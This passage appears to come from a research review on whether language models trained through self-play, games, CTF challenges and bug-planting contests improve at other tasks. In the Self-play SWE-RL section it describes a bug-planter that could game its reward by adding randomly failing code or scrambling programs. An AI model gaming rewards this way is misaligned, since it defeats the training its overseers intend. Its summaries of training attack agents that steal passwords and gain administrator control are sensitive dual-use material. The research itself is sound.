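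However, the fixed opponents also differed in strength from a copy of the model. As the Elo model suggests, a beginner learns little from losing every game to Gemini, but a beginner playing a copy of itself wins about half the time from the start. The 10-point gap could therefore come from having an opponent of the right strength, whether or not that opponent learns. A study could test this by training the model against a series of frozen opponents chosen to match its current level.

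The paper also reports that the self-play model won 52.3, 51.7 and 50.9 percent of games against versions of itself from 16 steps earlier, and presents this as a sign that its opponents became harder as it improved. But a model that had stopped learning would also win about half of these games. The self-play model's win rate against Gemini, which it had not trained against, is better evidence of progress. It rose from 12.5 to 67.4 percent, although most of the figures seem to come from only 16 matches per game.

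### The spurious-rewards objection

As the first section described, random rewards gave one Qwen mathematics model most of the gain it got from correct rewards. Self-play might therefore be raising Qwen models' scores without the models learning anything from the games.

*Checking the Checkers* gives three competing explanations for the effect. The first is that clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, favours habits the model already has, such as writing code-like steps. The second is that the model may have already seen the test, which fits the finding that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. The third is that the effect depends on the model's strength, since random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family.

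The wording of the prompt may matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model on random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. Final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether a mathematics instruction came with the tokens, so a prompt can bring out useful behaviour even when neither the question nor the reward contains any information. The score before training, from which researchers measure the gain, can also be misleading. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, and leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can shift that score.

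Both points could apply to game training. *Stratagem*, which used a system built on SPIRAL, prompted the model in its games to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Its mathematics test used the same words, so in every game the model also practiced following the instruction that comes with the test questions.

Liu and colleagues reply that the model's performance collapsed when it played against an opponent making random moves, even though the rewards were partly random. They also note that playing against fixed opponents did not improve the model, which is hard to explain if the prompt and format alone were enough to produce gains. The method also helped models outside the Qwen family.

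I don't think playing a random opponent is equivalent to receiving a random reward, since good moves still win more often. Liu and colleagues did not try a cleaner test, which would be to run normal self-play but toss a coin to decide who gets +1. The evidence from other model families is also mixed. Octothinker, a Llama-family model, gained 8.0 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0. The objection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result, but it is a good reason not to rely on the Qwen scores alone.

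### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

A player can win with a rule of thumb that works only in one game, such as betting whenever it has a king. SPIRAL rewards this exactly as much as a careful calculation. Stratagem tries to favour reasoning that might be useful elsewhere, by having GPT-4 grade the model's text and changing the advantage to

A′ = A × φ + 0.2ψ

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The score ψ runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. A win through a rule of thumb may therefore earn almost no credit. Oddly, the multiplication also means that a losing player takes the full penalty if it reasoned abstractly but may take none if it used a rule of thumb.

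The researchers also reran SPIRAL from its official code with Qwen3-4B-Base, which provides a check on the original result. Averaged over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks, the base model scored 33.1, SPIRAL 37.5 and Stratagem 43.3. SPIRAL's gain of 4.4 points was less than half the 10.5 that Liu and colleagues found. The two groups used different test settings, and some of the tests are very small. On one mathematics contest, for example, Stratagem's score doubled from 10 to 20 percent with three more correct answers out of 30. Even so, a gain that varies this much between laboratories is a poor basis for estimating how much competition helps.

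Stratagem's extra 5.8 points over SPIRAL come from the judgement of GPT-4, a stronger model, rather than from competition, so the method is partly a form of teaching. The average was 40.8 without ψ, one of the method's two scores, so both scores seem to contribute. Training on ordinary problems with GPT-4's grades would show whether the games are needed.

Human ratings provide some support for the idea that training on games changes how a model reasons. Five annotators rated how abstract each model's reasoning was during games, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The base model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. The annotators only read reasoning from games, so their ratings don't show that the change carried over to mathematics.

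### GameSmith and matched training data

Three games are not many to learn from, and earlier methods had the same limitation. SPAG (2024) trained a model on a competitive version of the word game Taboo, and MARSHAL (2026) used self-play on a handful of hand-written strategy games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent new games. It also made the best comparisons so far between training on games and training on other material.

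GPT-5 wrote each game inside a template whose fixed code handled scoring and hidden information, so a faulty game could not change how the reward worked. In one of the new board games, placing a stone flips the stones in line with it. In one of the card games, the hand closest to a target sum without going over wins.

A game's code can run without errors and still pick the wrong winner. To catch this, the researchers had another model write a second version of each game from its written rules, then played the same moves in both versions and rejected the game if the results differed. When they deliberately reversed the winner in three games, this was the only check that detected the change. They kept 26 of 80 proposed games, which together with SPIRAL's three formed 29 families with 336 variants.

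Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to reproduce its reasoning and moves (distillation) without playing an opponent themselves. Other copies of the small models learned from the same teacher, with the same number of tokens, but from different material. In the second stage, the small models that had learned from the new games played against themselves.

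The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects and positions. Every column except the first and last describes a model trained only by copying the teacher.

| Model | Original | Moves without reasoning | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | New games | New games, then self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
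| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 15.3 points from imitating a stronger model's answers to ordinary problems, and 17.0 from imitating play in the new games. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is about games.

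The new games did better than non-game problems on three of the four models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points, but the non-game problems did better on Mistral-Nemo, by 5.8 points. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.7 on mathematics tests after training on games and 40.6 after training on the non-game problems, even though 43 percent of the non-game problems were mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the new games helped because they involve a lot of arithmetic. A different set of problems might have changed which kind of training did better.

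The column for moves without reasoning was supposed to measure the effect of format. The researchers deleted the teacher's reasoning from the game examples and kept the boxed moves. This taught the models to begin almost every response with the answer, which three of them often wrapped in square brackets, like a game move. The low scores show how much damage this did, but not how much of the other models' improvement came from learning to use the box. The comparison between games and ordinary problems avoids this difficulty because both sets of examples used the same format.

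### What self-play added

SPIRAL's running averages work badly when there are hundreds of variants, because a model plays each one only a few times. Li and colleagues replaced them with a method called CRAB, which combines recent results with a prediction based on the other games:

b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ)

Here ȳ is the average result of the K other games in the same batch with the same variant and seat, m is the prediction, and κ sets the prediction's weight. In the main experiment K and κ were both 4, so the average and the prediction counted equally. If the other four games averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position was before each move, so a player gets less credit for moves made when it was already winning.

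With this method, self-play added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4. With SPIRAL's running averages on the same games, the four models' scores changed by +0.2, +1.7, −0.6 and −0.2 points, in the same order. So whether self-play helped at all depended partly on a detail of the training algorithm.

Even the gains reported with CRAB may be slightly overstated. Li and colleagues scored the distilled models at the end of training but reported self-play scores from a checkpoint selected from several saved during the run. Scores vary by chance, so picking a good checkpoint can produce a small gain even if the model hasn't improved. This could easily account for the gain of 0.3. It is less of a worry for Qwen3-4B-Base, which stayed above its starting score at every checkpoint.

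The study also lacks a comparison model that had the same reinforcement learning on non-game problems after distillation, so we can't tell how much of the 2.4 points came from playing an opponent and how much from further practice with a checkable reward.

Self-play hardly improved the models at the games either. On variants kept out of training, the distilled model won 39.7 percent of its series against an instruction-tuned Qwen model before self-play and 42.5 percent after. Draws may have limited learning in the original SPIRAL games, because even a strong opponent stops providing new problems once a game is nearly solved. During training on those three games, the share of draws rose from roughly 10 percent to between 25 and 31 percent, as happens in noughts and crosses once both players are competent. On the new games, the share ended between 5 and 15 percent.

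### Variety matters more than quantity

Li and colleagues also varied the number of game families while keeping the number of examples fixed. The average score for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between 4 and 8. When they used all 29 families, adding examples raised the average to 62.3 at about 1,000 examples and made almost no difference after that. As with XLand, a wider range of games seems to produce broader skill. The models in this experiment were copying a teacher, so variety evidently helps even without competition.

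The skills the games used most also improved most. After distillation on the new games, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 28.5 points in logic and 18.9 in tracking objects and positions, compared with 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in knowledge. Self-play then improved logic the most. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements.

Games can improve reasoning without an opponent at all. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks such as puzzles, navigation and arcade games, where the model faces an environment instead of a rival that learns. They then tested it on 3,100 reasoning problems from a collection called Reasoning Gym:

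| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.04% |
| Code problems | 58.98% |
| Mathematics problems | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The lead over mathematics is small but larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions (95 percent interval: 0.38 to 2.02 points). The interval doesn't account for differences between training runs. The comparison may also favour games, because the mathematics model was trained on only 100 problems, while a game can generate a new level every time. Still, a gain of more than 7 points shows that a learning opponent isn't necessary for this kind of transfer.

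Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change in performance on harder mathematics contests or on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The SWE-bench result is more relevant to security agents than the results on reasoning puzzles, because finding and fixing faults in programs is much closer to what those agents do.

### How much belongs to competition

The table below roughly divides each model's total gain into three parts, based on GameSmith's results. The first column is the gain from copying answers to ordinary problems, the second is the difference made by copying game play instead, and the third is what self-play added.

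| Model | Imitation | Games instead of problems | Self-play | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 10.6 | −5.8 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 7.5 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 11.1 |

Self-play accounts for 3 to 16 percent of the total. This range is closer to an upper limit on competition's contribution than an estimate of it, because reinforcement learning on puzzles might have produced some of the same gain.

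The order of training affects this division, because imitation came first and may have produced improvements that self-play could have produced by itself. SPIRAL's base models gained up to 10.5 points from self-play without a teacher. But the model with the largest gain improved by 12.0 points when trained on mathematics problems, so most of SPIRAL's improvement probably reflects practice at reasoning and answering. The fixed-opponent results suggest that an evenly matched rival can make this practice much more effective. Such a rival supplies problems of suitable difficulty without anyone having to write them, but puzzles and mathematics problems can also provide this practice.

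The SPIRAL and GameSmith results are fairly consistent for models that have already had post-training, with self-play adding between 0 and 3 points on reasoning tests. An unknown part of that gain is due to competition. All of these models are small, with 12 billion weights or fewer, so larger ones might respond differently.

It is also unclear whether self-play creates new abilities or only elicits existing ones. Liu and colleagues had the models answer each question in three mathematics contests 32 times. That was enough for a small version of the many-attempts test, but they reported only the average score.

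## Language models trained on capture-the-flag and network attack tasks

Training language models on security challenges makes them considerably better at solving such challenges. It is mostly unknown whether they also get better at other tasks, because few studies have checked, and their results are mixed or have a simpler explanation than transfer. Nearly all of this training uses fixed puzzles with no defender. The main exception, a small student project, trained an attacker and a defender against each other but tested them only on the network where they had trained.

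### Imitating solved challenges

Organisers of CTF contests usually shut down the target machines afterwards, which leaves little for an agent to practise on. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, rebuilt 658 old challenges, each in its own container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer). Two large open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, together solved 274 of these. For 150 challenges, the researchers had solutions written by human players, which they gave the models as hints and later deleted from the records of the attempts. They kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, 486 in all, and trained three smaller models to imitate them.

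*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by the same team, generated training data without target machines. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324 played the contestant and another played the computer. The second copy could see a human solution and the flag, so it could invent plausible output and give a hint when the contestant got stuck. This produced 9,464 training examples from 6,188 written solutions.

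The table shows the percentage of 323 challenges, taken from three CTF benchmarks, that each model solved.

| Model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

(He and colleagues' survey puts Cyber-Zero's best gain at 13.1 points, but the paper's own results give 11.4.)

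After training, the largest CTF-Dojo model solved 32 more challenges than before, half of them from a benchmark for high-school students. It scored slightly higher than its teacher models (30.3 and 24.5 percent), probably because it was trained only on their successful attempts, some of which they had made with hints.

Zhuo and colleagues also changed details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts. This was sensible, since Ondřej and colleagues had found that several agents failed in NetSecGame when the addresses changed. Over four attempts, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges with these changes and 169 without them. This doesn't show that the trained models learned more general skills, because Qwen3-Coder was one of the teachers and its weights stayed the same. Some of the increase may also have come from repairing challenges that the automatic set-up had misconfigured.

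Both projects report results only on CTF challenges. They used the same harness for the training examples and the tests, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to operate the harness. A comparison model trained on ordinary computer tasks in that harness would have shown how much.

### From software engineering to security

Cyber-Zero tests transfer in the other direction, from software repair to security. Zhuo and colleagues gave the same security challenges to two SWE-agent-LM models, which another team had trained to repair software. Both did worse than general-purpose models of the same size, and the smaller one solved none of the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skills from debugging and writing code do not transfer to security.

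However, they also found that the smaller model was failing to follow basic instructions. A model that can't use the harness will score zero whatever it knows about security. The scores after Cyber-Zero training are more informative, because by then all the models had practised with the harness:

| Model | Before security training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0.0 | 16.7 |
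| Qwen2.5, 32B | 23.2 | 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7 | 26.3 |

The software models almost caught up with the general models, so most of their original deficit probably came from problems with instructions and format. But they did not overtake the general models, so their training in software repair gave them no visible advantage. This is weak evidence against the idea that security training will help with other computer work, although transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other.

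### Rewarding captured flags

Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own solutions instead of copying a teacher's, but the model needs some early successes to learn from. In *CyAgent*, Li tried it with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first step of a single CTF challenge. The model made about 350 attempts in eight hours and never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues had the same problem with humanoids that fell over before they could win.

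*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) avoided this by starting with easy puzzles and giving partial credit. A program generated 5,000 code-breaking challenges, and Llama-3.1-8B could write and run Python to solve them. The model could earn 1 point for the correct flag and up to 0.8 more for a properly written request to run code, code that ran without errors, and an answer in the right format.

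The model learned the answer format first. The share of answers in the right format rose from about 40 to nearly 80 percent within the first 50 training steps, while the share of correct solutions rose gradually from 10 to 30 percent over all 250 steps. This slower rise suggests that the model learned more than the format. The trained model solved 88 to 90 percent of new puzzles of the same kind at least once in eight tries. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the starting score as 35 percent in one place and 10 percent in another. The lower figure may include hard puzzles that were missing from the later test.

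Muzsai and colleagues then tried two outside tests. They trained three versions of the model: one with hints, one without, and one with hints only in the first half of training.

| Change in the share solved within eight tries | With hints | Without hints | Hints at first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| picoCTF, 120 challenges of six kinds | +11 points | +1 | +11 |
| Multiple-choice questions on cryptography | 0 | −1 | +15 |

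The picoCTF set includes web security and forensics as well as cryptography, but the researchers do not break the results down by category, so we can't tell whether skills transferred between kinds of security work. The agent also couldn't handle attached files well, and 95 of the 120 challenges have them. An 11-point gain is about 13 challenges, which could all have come from the 25 without files.

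The 15-point gain on multiple-choice questions may only mean that one model gave a usable answer more often, rather than that its skills transferred to a new kind of task. Given eight tries at each question, the best version answered only 19 percent correctly. Each question had four to eight options, so if one option was correct, eight random guesses would find it at least 66 percent of the time. The models must therefore have usually failed to give a usable answer.

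*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. Ten of the 12 test scenarios involved types of flaw that were also in the training set, and the paper leaves transfer to other security tasks for future work.

### A test on ordinary shell commands

Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026), in *unix-ctf*, measured something outside security. They built a generator that hides flags in Linux containers using operating system features such as file timestamps. They trained Qwen3-8B in two ways, with reinforcement learning alone and with a short period of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. In the imitation stage, the model learned from 492 successful sessions by another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which were meant only to teach it the harness's format.

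| Test | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New hiding techniques (225 tasks) | 11.6% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
| InterCode-CTF (100 challenges) | 23% | 32% | 23% |
| Ordinary shell commands (60 tasks) | 80% | 87% | 70% |

On the ordinary commands, one version gained four tasks and the other lost six. With only 60 tasks, these differences could easily be chance. The test was fairly crude, because it gave partial credit and the table counts any score of at least 0.5 as a success. No version scored 0.8 or higher on any task, and one component of the score was zero for every version. Training on this kind of CTF had no clear effect on everyday use of the same command line.

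The ranking of the two trained versions also reversed between tests. The version that was better at finding flags hidden in new ways did no better than the original model on InterCode-CTF, a set of human-written challenges. If a gain can disappear between two sets of flag-finding puzzles, tests on less similar tasks are essential. However, each version came from a single training run, so some of the reversal could be due to chance.

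### A security model that improved at mathematics

Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a model made by the technology company Cisco, had the largest gains outside security. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's score on MATH, a set of contest problems, from 33.1 to 43.3 percent. Its score for following instructions rose by 12.7 points.

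Neither result is evidence of transfer from security, because the reinforcement learning also included mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Yang and colleagues call both results direct improvements. The model had already been trained to imitate about two million worked examples. Roughly a third were mathematics and coding, and just over a quarter were security. The security material consisted of questions and classification tasks, such as matching a reported flaw to its general type, and did not involve breaking into anything.

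Scores rose on some tests that the training did not target. The table compares these scores with those of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which was built from the same security model but without this kind of reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After | Sibling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 33.1 | 43.3 | 43.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.0 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
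| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 9.6 | 54.8 | 58.4 |
| A similar test (2WikiMultihopQA) | 24.4 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 82.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |

The model still scored below its sibling on HotpotQA after a 45-point rise, which makes the gain less impressive. Yang and colleagues think the low starting scores on the two document tests came mainly from poor instruction following. If they are right, reinforcement learning largely corrected that problem. On BBH and 2WikiMultihopQA, the model's gains took it past its sibling's scores and may reflect better reasoning, but mathematics training could have produced them just as well as security training.

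The model also did slightly worse at writing programs, and its score on a test of multi-step security reasoning fell from 44.0 to 41.1 percent. The researchers would have had to repeat the reinforcement learning without the security tasks to isolate their effect.

### An attacker and a defender in one network

In a 2026 course project, two Stanford students tried attacker-defender training directly. They built a company network of four machines with deliberate flaws, then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B to break in and another to secure the machines. Both worked on the live network at the same time. At each turn, a small trained neural network picked a machine and a tool, and the language model wrote the command. The attacker earned more reward the further it got, and the defender lost the same amount but earned reward for closing flaws.

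| Result | Without training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker obtained passwords | 5% of matches | 71% |
| Attacker captured an ordinary user's flag | 2% | 21% |
| Attacker captured an administrator's flag | 0% | 3% |
| Defender's commands that worked | 51% | 76% |

The attacker learned to chain several steps. It used stolen passwords to log in to another machine and, in one match, then gained full control. That success is the 3 percent in the table, which implies that there were only 30 to 40 matches. The students trained each configuration once.

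The students had to adjust the rewards a lot. The attacker scanned the network over and over when the reward for valid commands was too high, and it stopped after stealing passwords when stolen passwords earned a bonus. A model with 2 billion weights never got beyond harmless connection tests. The trained attacker with 9 billion weights earned a lower average reward than the untrained one because it attempted difficult steps that often failed. The students therefore judged progress by how far each attack got.

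The learning defender probably contributed little to the attacker's progress. The students gave the network many overlapping flaws so that a single repair would not shut the attacker out. In one match they describe, the defender kept deleting files from the web server while the attacker logged in with a stolen password. Within a match, the defender also tended to repeat whichever repair worked most reliably. The attacker often had no need to change its approach, so there was little sign of an autocurriculum.

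The project did not train any attacker alone or against a fixed defender, so it can't show whether competition helped. It also tested the agents on the same four machines, where memorising the layout and accounts would have been useful. It did not measure any skill outside security.

### The missing experiment

Studies of other kinds of agent training suggest some better ways to test for transfer. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks, followed by tests on six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers collected the training data. Scores improved significantly overall and on the four newer benchmarks alone. The paper attributes this to better habits for finishing a task, since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Security training might teach similar habits,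 such as checking whether a command worked before moving on.

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) divides command-line tasks into eight fields, one of which is security. Training on about 800 tasks from two fields, debugging and system administration, also improved performance in others, such as data processing and numerical work. A simple first experiment would be to train a model on the security tasks alone and test the model on the other seven fields. This would show whether security practice transfers, but not whether competing against an opponent affects that transfer.

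A full experiment would train five versions of the same model with equal amounts of computation and the same harness:

| Version | Training |
| --- | --- |
| Format | Reward only for valid commands and correctly formatted answers |
| Ordinary work | Administration and software repair on the same machines |
| Fixed puzzles | Breaking in and patching known flaws, with no opponent |
| Fixed opponents | Attack and defence against frozen models of similar strength |
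| Self-play | Attack and defence against a copy that is also learning |

Comparing models trained through self-play, against fixed opponents and on fixed puzzles would separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of the opponent learning. Comparing models trained on fixed puzzles with models trained on ordinary work would show whether security tasks are especially useful for training. The puzzles need to include patching because a self-play model practises both attack and defence.

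The model has to be capable enough to earn some reward from the start, and the networks should change between matches so that the model can't memorise one. Repairs must also be able to stop an attack, or the defender will have little influence on what the attacker learns. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a model from another family.

The researchers would then test each version against new opponents and on new networks, and afterwards on software repair, planning, mathematics and office tasks. Many of these tests already exist. The suite in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, covers software development, finding and exploiting flaws, and workplace tasks. The researchers should also run the many-attempts test on any skill that improves.

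Each version needs several training runs. If repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run each and 1.3 points with five. With five runs each, a gap would need to be about 3 points to be statistically significant. The largest gain from self-play in GameSmith was 2.8 points, so an effect of that size could still go undetected.

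## Bug-planting contests and other agent training: planning and tool use

The closest work to that experiment so far involves repairing software instead of hacking networks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in real programs and to repair them, using a method from December 2025 called Self-play SWE-RL. The model got better at repairs and improved more than a copy trained on human-written tasks. But rewarding the bug-planter for making repairs difficult added almost nothing, and training on varied tasks with no opponent has produced gains of similar size.

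### How Self-play SWE-RL works

The planter and the repairer share the same weights and differ only in their instructions. Both can use a command line and a file editor. They start with a container that holds a real program and the software it depends on, but no information about its tests. One round has six steps:

1. The planter explores the program, works out how to run its tests and picks a set that passes.
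2. It breaks the program by removing large pieces of code or by undoing old changes recorded in the version history.
3. It deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. This imitates real bugs, which often survive because no test catches them.
4. Automatic checks confirm that tests which used to pass now fail, and that every file the planter changed contributes to the failure.
5. The repairer gets the broken program and a record of the deleted tests, which show how the program should behave. It edits the code and submits a repair.
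6. The system restores the original tests and runs them, so the repairer can't pass by tampering with them.

The system also erases the version history before step 5, because the repairer could otherwise copy the original code from it.

The repairer makes about eight attempts at each bug and earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The planter's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

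| Outcome | Planter's reward |
| --- | --- |
| The bug fails the automatic checks | −1 |
| Every repair succeeds, or none does | −0.8 |
| Some repairs succeed | 1 − 1.8s |

A bug that the repairer fixes once in eight attempts earns the planter 0.775, while one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. The planter therefore does best with bugs that are hard to fix, but not so hard that all eight attempts would probably fail. Its expected reward is highest when each attempt has roughly a one in four chance of working. The contest is not zero-sum, since both sides lose points when every attempt fails.

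A failed repair leaves the program broken in a new way, and the system turns some of these failures into new tasks for the repairer. Wei and colleagues call the new bugs higher-order bugs. They resemble ordinary programming mistakes more than deleted code does, because the model made them while trying to write something that worked. The system creates tasks this way only once per bug, since further rounds would probably repeat existing bugs.

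### What the model learned, and from what

The researchers started with a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. These benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, whereas the training tasks specified problems only through tests, so the skill carried over to a new kind of instruction. This is still near transfer, because the work and the tools were much the same.

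A model that has had no reinforcement learning can gain a lot from almost any practice, as SPIRAL's base models did, so the comparison with a second copy of the model is more informative. The second copy trained on the same programs with the same settings, but used human-written issues and tests. The self-play model scored higher than this copy on both benchmarks throughout training.

Wei and colleagues also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

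| Version | Difference from full self-play | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair only | Practises on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs | Worse than self-play |
| Planting only | Never learns from repairs | Performance fell during training |
| No reward for difficulty | Planter earns +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one | Almost as good as self-play |
| Unguided planting | Planter gets no advice on how to create bugs | Worst of three sets of instructions |

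The repair-only version doesn't isolate what the opponent adds, because it changes two things at once. The supply of bugs stops adapting to the model, and the model gets no practice planting them. That practice could be useful in itself, because planting a bug involves exploring unfamiliar code, running tests and working out which parts depend on each other.

The version without a reward for difficulty is a better test of whether rivalry matters. The planter gained nothing by making bugs harder to repair, yet the final scores hardly changed. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the planter what makes a bug difficult. A clearer signal might work better. The bugs also kept changing in this version, because the planter shared its weights with the repairer. The results therefore suggest that a steady supply of new, valid bugs helps, but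 they offer little evidence that the planter must be rewarded for making them difficult.

The planter's instructions also mattered. Without guidance, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove code worked better, and telling it to also use old changes from the version history worked best, probably because the bugs were more varied and realistic.

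### When the planter stops teaching

In chess, a player who keeps improving against itself has to get better at chess. Wei and colleagues point out that a bug-planter has easier ways to collect its reward. It could add code that fails at random with the right probability, then scramble the program so that nobody could find the fault. It could also make one narrow type of problem steadily harder. In both cases the planter would keep its ideal success rate while the repairer learned little. They therefore recommend basing the bugs on real code and stopping self-play before the planter finds such tricks.

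A milder version of this problem has appeared in practice. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to plant and repair bugs in short programs. The planter's bugs became harder for a fixed repairer, and the repairer got better at fixing bugs from a fixed planter. But on realistic bugs in 127 held-out programming tasks, performance rose early in training and then fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. The planter had drifted towards bugs that broke the tests but looked little like real mistakes.

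Choi and colleagues reduced the drift by rewarding the planter for bugs that resembled a collection of 900 realistic examples, and by having the repairer practise on some of them. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 points over ordinary self-play. But the examples came from the same four sources as the test bugs, so some of the gain may come from practice on bugs like those in the test. The drift suggests that attacker-defender training in general can improve both agents by every internal measure while making them worse at the job they are meant to learn.

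### What a frozen teacher changes

Self-play also stalls when the bugs are too hard. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a student model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded on every attempt on three. Their training algorithm compares successful attempts with failed ones, so the model could learn only from the other 13 bugs.

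SWE-growth adds a teacher whose weights never change, by default the stronger Qwen3.6-35B. If the student always fails on a bug but the teacher fixes it at least twice in four tries, the student learns to imitate the teacher's repair. The student then tries again, and trains by reinforcement learning on the bugs it now fixes only some of the time and less often than the teacher. The planter earns a reward when its bug is useful for either stage.

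This makes the planter less of an opponent. Its reward depends on finding bugs the student can learn from, and training the planter made its bugs easier. The share that the student fixed on all four attempts rose from 8.7 to 24.0 percent.

The table shows average scores over three evaluations. The researchers did not train any of the models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
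| --- | --- | --- |
| Student before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| After imitating a teacher on about 6,800 tasks | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| After self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| After self-play with teacher demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| After SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Teacher | 38.5% | 42.1% |

In the researchers' own version of Wei and colleagues' method, self-play alone added only 1.4 and 2.1 points, both close to the variation between evaluations. This was not a fair repeat of the original experiment, because the student had already had extensive post-training and the new bugs came from just 101 software issues. Still, the result suggests that self-play does not typically add 8 to 10 points to a model that is already well trained.

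Part of SWE-growth's advantage comes from demonstrations, and the rest seems to come from choosing which bugs to learn from. The student was also trained briefly at the start on solutions from a third model, Kimi K3. Without this initial training, the final scores were 30.5 and 15.8 percent.

There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. TerminalBench has 89 tasks, so the 6.2-point improvement amounts to five or six more successes. The first full round of training made only 14 updates to the student's weights, with a learning rate one-thousandth of that in the office-work study described below, and it is surprising that so little training changed the scores this much. Each method was also apparently trained only once, though it was evaluated several times.

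More bugs did not reliably lead to more transfer. When the researchers increased the number of source issues from 101 to 1,000, the best SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 32.0 to 33.3 percent, but the TerminalBench score fell from 17.5 to 16.1 percent.

### How far agent skills spread without an opponent

Training without an opponent provides a baseline for judging how much an opponent contributes to the transfer of planning and tool use between different kinds of agent work. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four simulated environments at a time, then tested it in the other three. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In their early experiments, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environment rose.

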